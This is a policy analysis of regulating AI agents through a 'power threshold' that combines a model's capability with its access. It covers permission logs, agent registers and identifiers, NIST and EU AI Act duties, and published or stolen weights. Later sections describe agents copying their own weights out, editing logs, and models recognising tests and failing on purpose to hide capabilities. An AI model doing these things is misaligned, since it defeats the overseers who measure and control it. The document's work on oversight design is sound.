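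A deployment must meet the duty in its own cell of the table and the duties in every cell that is above it, to its left, or both.

| | Limited power | Moderate power | Extensive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Keep a record of what the system can access | Enforce spending and rate limits; test recovery from errors | Require approval for irreversible actions above a fixed possible loss |
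| **Moderate capability** | Test the model again before giving it new tools | Monitor its actions without relying on its explanations | Have an equally capable model attack the barriers; make a written case that serious sabotage is unlikely |
| **High capability** | Filter dangerous requests; restrict sensitive uses; protect the model's weights | Obtain an outside review before deployment | Do not deploy unless the outside reviewer accepts the safety case; keep critical resources out of the system's direct control |

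Since A, B and C use the same model, they are always in the same row. If the model's capability is moderate, A's operator must keep records and test the model before adding tools. The operators of B and C must also limit, monitor and test their systems, and argue that serious sabotage is unlikely. If a new version of the model can help someone make a weapon, all three move to the bottom row. A then needs filters and stronger security, even though its power has not changed.

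Knight's router would be in the top right cell, where the operator must enforce limits even though the program cannot reason. A company could move a deployment to the left by revoking access.

A deployment can also move down and to the right at the same time, because a more capable model may have more effective access and so a higher authority score. An upgrade could therefore bring stricter duties by raising both measures, even if nobody gives the system new permissions.

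## Who would measure, report and enforce a power threshold

A developer can test a model once before release, and the result applies to every copy. A system's power changes after release, because each company that uses the model decides what its own copy may do. Suppose 10,000 companies each run 20 agents, and each agent's access changes once a month. A regulator would have 200,000 deployments to oversee and about 6,700 changes a day, too many to approve in advance. If only 2% of the deployments were powerful enough to report, there would be 4,000 of them and about 130 changes a day, which a small office could track.

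The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, and that governments should be able to enforce the threshold. Verification and enforcement both require information about agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes that information as still limited.

### Who knows what

The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as the company that runs deployment C, the operations agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the company that runs a model and serves it to users, which is often the developer. That company can in principle see all of the model's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The table uses "deployer" in the AI Act's sense.

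| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and requests that pass through its own service | Customers' credentials, spending limits and approval rules |
| Cloud host | How much computing a customer uses, and who pays for it | What the customer's programs are for |
| Deployer | Its agents' permissions, budgets, users and supervision | How other companies use the same model |
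| Tool provider, such as a bank | Requests to its own service, and the account they come from | What the agent does elsewhere |
| Regulator | What the others report and what inspectors find | Almost everything else |

If C pays an invoice, the developer may see the model's request, but not how much money the account holds or whether a manager has to approve the payment. The deployer can look up both, so it is best placed to measure power. But the deployer usually can't test whether the model could break out of a sandbox, so the developer should have to supply the result of that test.

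### Records, registration and reassessment

A deployer's basic duty could be to keep a log of the permissions it grants. Each entry would give:

- the agent, and the model it runs on
- the resource and the right, such as "customer database, delete"
- any limit, such as $50,000 a day
- who granted the permission, and when it expires

An auditor could use this log to rebuild the access matrix for any past date. A log of the agent's actions would not be enough, because it would omit permissions the agent never used. Investigators still need action logs after a failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that these logs cover the whole chain of agents involved, including the messages between them.

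Only high-power deployments would have to be registered with a regulator. There is a precedent in financial markets, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size. Chan and colleagues explain that this information lets the commission combine data from different accounts and brokers. A register of agents could similarly reveal that a company had split one agent into several to stay under a limit.

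The deployer would also have to reassess an agent whenever its power might have grown. Some of these changes would not appear in the permission log. If B's company stopped reviewing releases, the coding agent's entry would stay the same. The company would therefore also have to track changes to the systems around its agents. Reductions in access could wait for the next routine report.

### Agent identifiers and certificates

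A register is of little use to a bank or website that can't tell which agent it is dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ID for each running agent, like an aircraft's tail number. The ID could lead to the person or company responsible without making the name public. It could also carry certificates showing which tools the agent can access and how much autonomy its operator has authorised.

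Existing login systems do part of this job. OAuth, a common standard, lets a program use someone's account without their password. But an OAuth token works for one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several services or connect the agent to helpers it has created. An ID that made both links would make it easier to add up an agent's total power.

Attackers could steal IDs, or use leaked records to find valuable targets, such as a certificate stating that C may spend $50,000 a day. The certifier may also be careless. The 2025 paper gives the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. There is evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

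Certificates about access would also go out of date quickly. A bank that checked C's certificate in the morning might not know that the operator had raised C's spending limit at noon, so the bank should check again before each large payment.

### American standards for agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, is studying how companies could identify their agents and control what those agents can access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project to demonstrate how to do this with existing standards. One of these standards represents access rules as a graph of users and resources, which could help an auditor trace a path like the one from B to the live service. Another lets a company create, update and revoke identities across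 many systems.

The paper asks how authorisation should change when an agent gets new tools, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. A duty to reassess agents would depend on the answers. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. It has since published a summary of them and is still inviting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new term for AI.)

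NIST's guidance will not be binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST frameworks often influence supervisors and the standards that buyers require. The project focuses on agents inside companies and for now excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It could give deployers better ways to record and limit access, but it does not define how much access is too much.

Many companies would struggle to produce accurate records today. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, describes several common practices that would leave gaps:

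- People give agents their own passwords, so the records show a person instead of an agent.
- Agents carry long-lived keys that give broad access to anyone who obtains them.
- Employees run agents on their own computers, where a central registry may miss them.

The American government has similar problems. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says that federal agencies have no unified system for identifying AI agents.

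### Limits enforced by banks, tool providers and cloud hosts

A payment firm could enforce C's $50,000 limit itself, so the limit would hold even if the deployer made a mistake or C changed its own settings. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks could also refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company.

However, each firm sees only its own part of an agent's activity. If C had accounts with five payment firms, and each enforced a daily limit of $50,000, C could spend $250,000 a day unless the firms shared a running total. An agent might also avoid rules for agents by using a website as a person would. Some limits should therefore apply to every customer, so that the bank does not have to work out which ones are human.

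The company that runs the model could watch for signs of power across many services. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging agents that make large transactions, use a lot of computing power, run many sub-agents or connect to many physical systems at once. The company could then pause the agent until it confirmed that the user approved. This comes close to a working power threshold, though they propose no numbers. This monitoring would also suit business customers who don't want the company to keep their data, because software can check actions as they happen without storing them.

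Cloud hosts can spot very large deployments by how much computing they use, and could ask the customers running them to show that they keep logs and identify their agents. Chipmakers may be able to help too. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware.

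### The EU's duties for deployers

The AI Act gives deployers their own duties, but most do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timetable guide, *AI Act*. For now, deployers mainly have to avoid prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and follow transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes.

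Once the postponed rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties would suit powerful agents, but whether they apply depends mainly on a system's purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't send an email. If C bought supplies and managed records for a furniture shop, it would probably not be high-risk, although it could delete all the shop's records.

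Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers take on the heavier duties of a provider if they substantially modify a system or turn it to a high-risk use. A power threshold could have a similar rule for deployers that give an agent far more access than the provider's instructions allow.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and did not publish the first standard until October 2026. A law on power could face the same problem if it took effect before anyone had agreed how to measure authority or reach. Delay also does not make rules easier to follow. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU gained time but left the Act's excessive demands largely unchanged.

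### Models used only inside the company that built them

When a developer uses a model only internally, it is also the deployer and may own the computers and tools, so it can observe almost everything in the table. But there may be no bank or outside tool provider to check its figures, and there are no customers to report problems. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

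A register would therefore have to include internal deployments, and inspectors would need the right to read permission logs at the company's offices. Some developers already review a model before staff use it, and those reviews could supply the first entry. Inspectors should also test connections themselves, because a developer may not know what its agents can reach. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to discover one case of unintended internet access.

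Current American guidance on this is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, advises developers to:

- limit agents to the access their tasks require
- allow connections only to approved network addresses where possible
- assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws
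- build ways to stop agents quickly
- notify the government of incidents

In this guidance, an incident involves agents taking significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's controls. A power threshold would apply earlier, when the developer gave an agent the access that could make such an incident serious.

### Models with downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't see what access people give their copies, limit what the copies can spend or take them back. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale of reversibility, publishing the weights would itself be R4, the irreversible level.

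A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore consider the most power a user could realistically give it, not what a typical user would. If people made 100,000 copies and one in 10,000 ran with administrator credentials and no supervision, there would be ten such deployments, even if the other 99,990 only answered questions. The model would belong in the extensive-power column of the two-way table of duties from the start, so whether the developer could safely publish it would depend on its capability. A power threshold adds almost nothing to a capability threshold for this decision.

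A power threshold would still be useful after a model's weights are published. A company that runs a downloaded model as its operations agent has a permission log, as other companies do, and its bank can enforce the same limits. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source tools for adding identifiers to such agents. They also suggest that courts or regulators could consider compliance when deciding a user's liability, which would give people who run their own agents a reason to cooperate.

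None of this would catch a determined criminal with private computers. Cloud hosts might notice thousands of copies, but a few copies could look like any other program. More intrusive monitoring would have serious drawbacks. A handful of companies supply most cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues warn that watching all their customers would amount to watching much of society.

### Stolen weights

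Thieves will not register a stolen model, and they can remove any limits built into the software around it. The developer may not even know about the theft. As with published weights, the developer has to consider how much power someone could give the model, but much earlier, because thieves can take weights it never intended to release.

Suppose a developer keeps a dangerous model in a closed laboratory with almost no access to other systems. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, the chance of a theft within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The model's low power in the laboratory would not limit the damage after a theft. The developer therefore has to match its security to the model's capability, and have it in place while the model is still in training.

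The thief could also be an agent that copies its own weights to an outside computer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to identify and restrict channels for doing this, including ways to run a model without monitoring. A limit on power helps directly here, because an agent with no access to the weights and no way to send them out would have to get past a barrier first.

Banks and other tool providers could still restrict a stolen model's use of their services by blocking payments or requests above a limit, even if they did not recognise the model. They could not stop a thief from using the model offline to plan an attack or design a weapon.

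### Reporting costs and confidential details

Reporting takes time and money. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to make certain high-risk systems comply with the AI Act. At the lower figure, a company with 50 such systems would pay about €1.2 million. A permission log should cost much less than this compliance work, unless a firm's records are so poor that it has to rebuild them. Tests of recovery and human review would add to the cost.

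A detailed register would also help attackers by showing which agents had administrator credentials, and it could reveal a company's suppliers and plans to competitors. Most of this detail could stay with the company. The regulator might receive only C's spending limit, the kinds of records C can delete and the date of the last successful recovery test. An inspector could read the account names on site if there was a reason to.

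Users' privacy needs protection as well. If someone's agent books their doctor's appointments and sends their messages, its log is largely a record of that person's life. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents would mean for the people behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records an investigator can see and in how much detail. A threshold that excluded ordinary personal assistants would avoid much of the problem.

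### Incentives to under-report

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey worried that AI companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Deployers would have the same incentive to understate a system's power. If registering an agent costs €30,000 and a regulator catches 5% of deployers who don't register, the fine would have to exceed €600,000 before hiding an agent cost more, on average, than registering it.

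A regulator could catch more of them by comparing records. If a deployer reported that C could spend $10,000 a day, but its bank had set a limit of $50,000, the regulator would see the difference. If such comparisons raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over €60,000 would be enough. Comparing records works best for money and computing, where another company also keeps records, and poorly for access to a deployer's own databases.

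Companies might also avoid keeping records that could show they had crossed a threshold. Regulators could discourage this by assuming that any access a deployer can't document is extensive. They should punish concealment more heavily than self-reported mistakes, or staff will have a reason not to look for mistakes.

### Models that recognise tests

Capability testing has problems that are harder to solve with better records. Tests before release can't cover every tool or modification that customers might add later. Models may also recognise a test and hide what they can do.

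Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 80% of the time, but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see a success rate of 0.1 × 80% = 8%. If the threshold is 50%, they will conclude that the model is safely below it. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure. Recognising a test is a skill, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

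An advantage of measuring power is that a model can't change a bank's record of its spending limit by behaving differently in a test. But an agent with administrator credentials might be able to edit a log on its deployer's systems, so the deployer should keep the log where the agent can't write to it. Auditors should also get financial records directly from the bank.

The margin for effective access also depends on a test, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately fail to escape. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before a developer relies on them. If a human attacker gets through a barrier that the model did not, the auditor should count everything behind it as within the model's reach.
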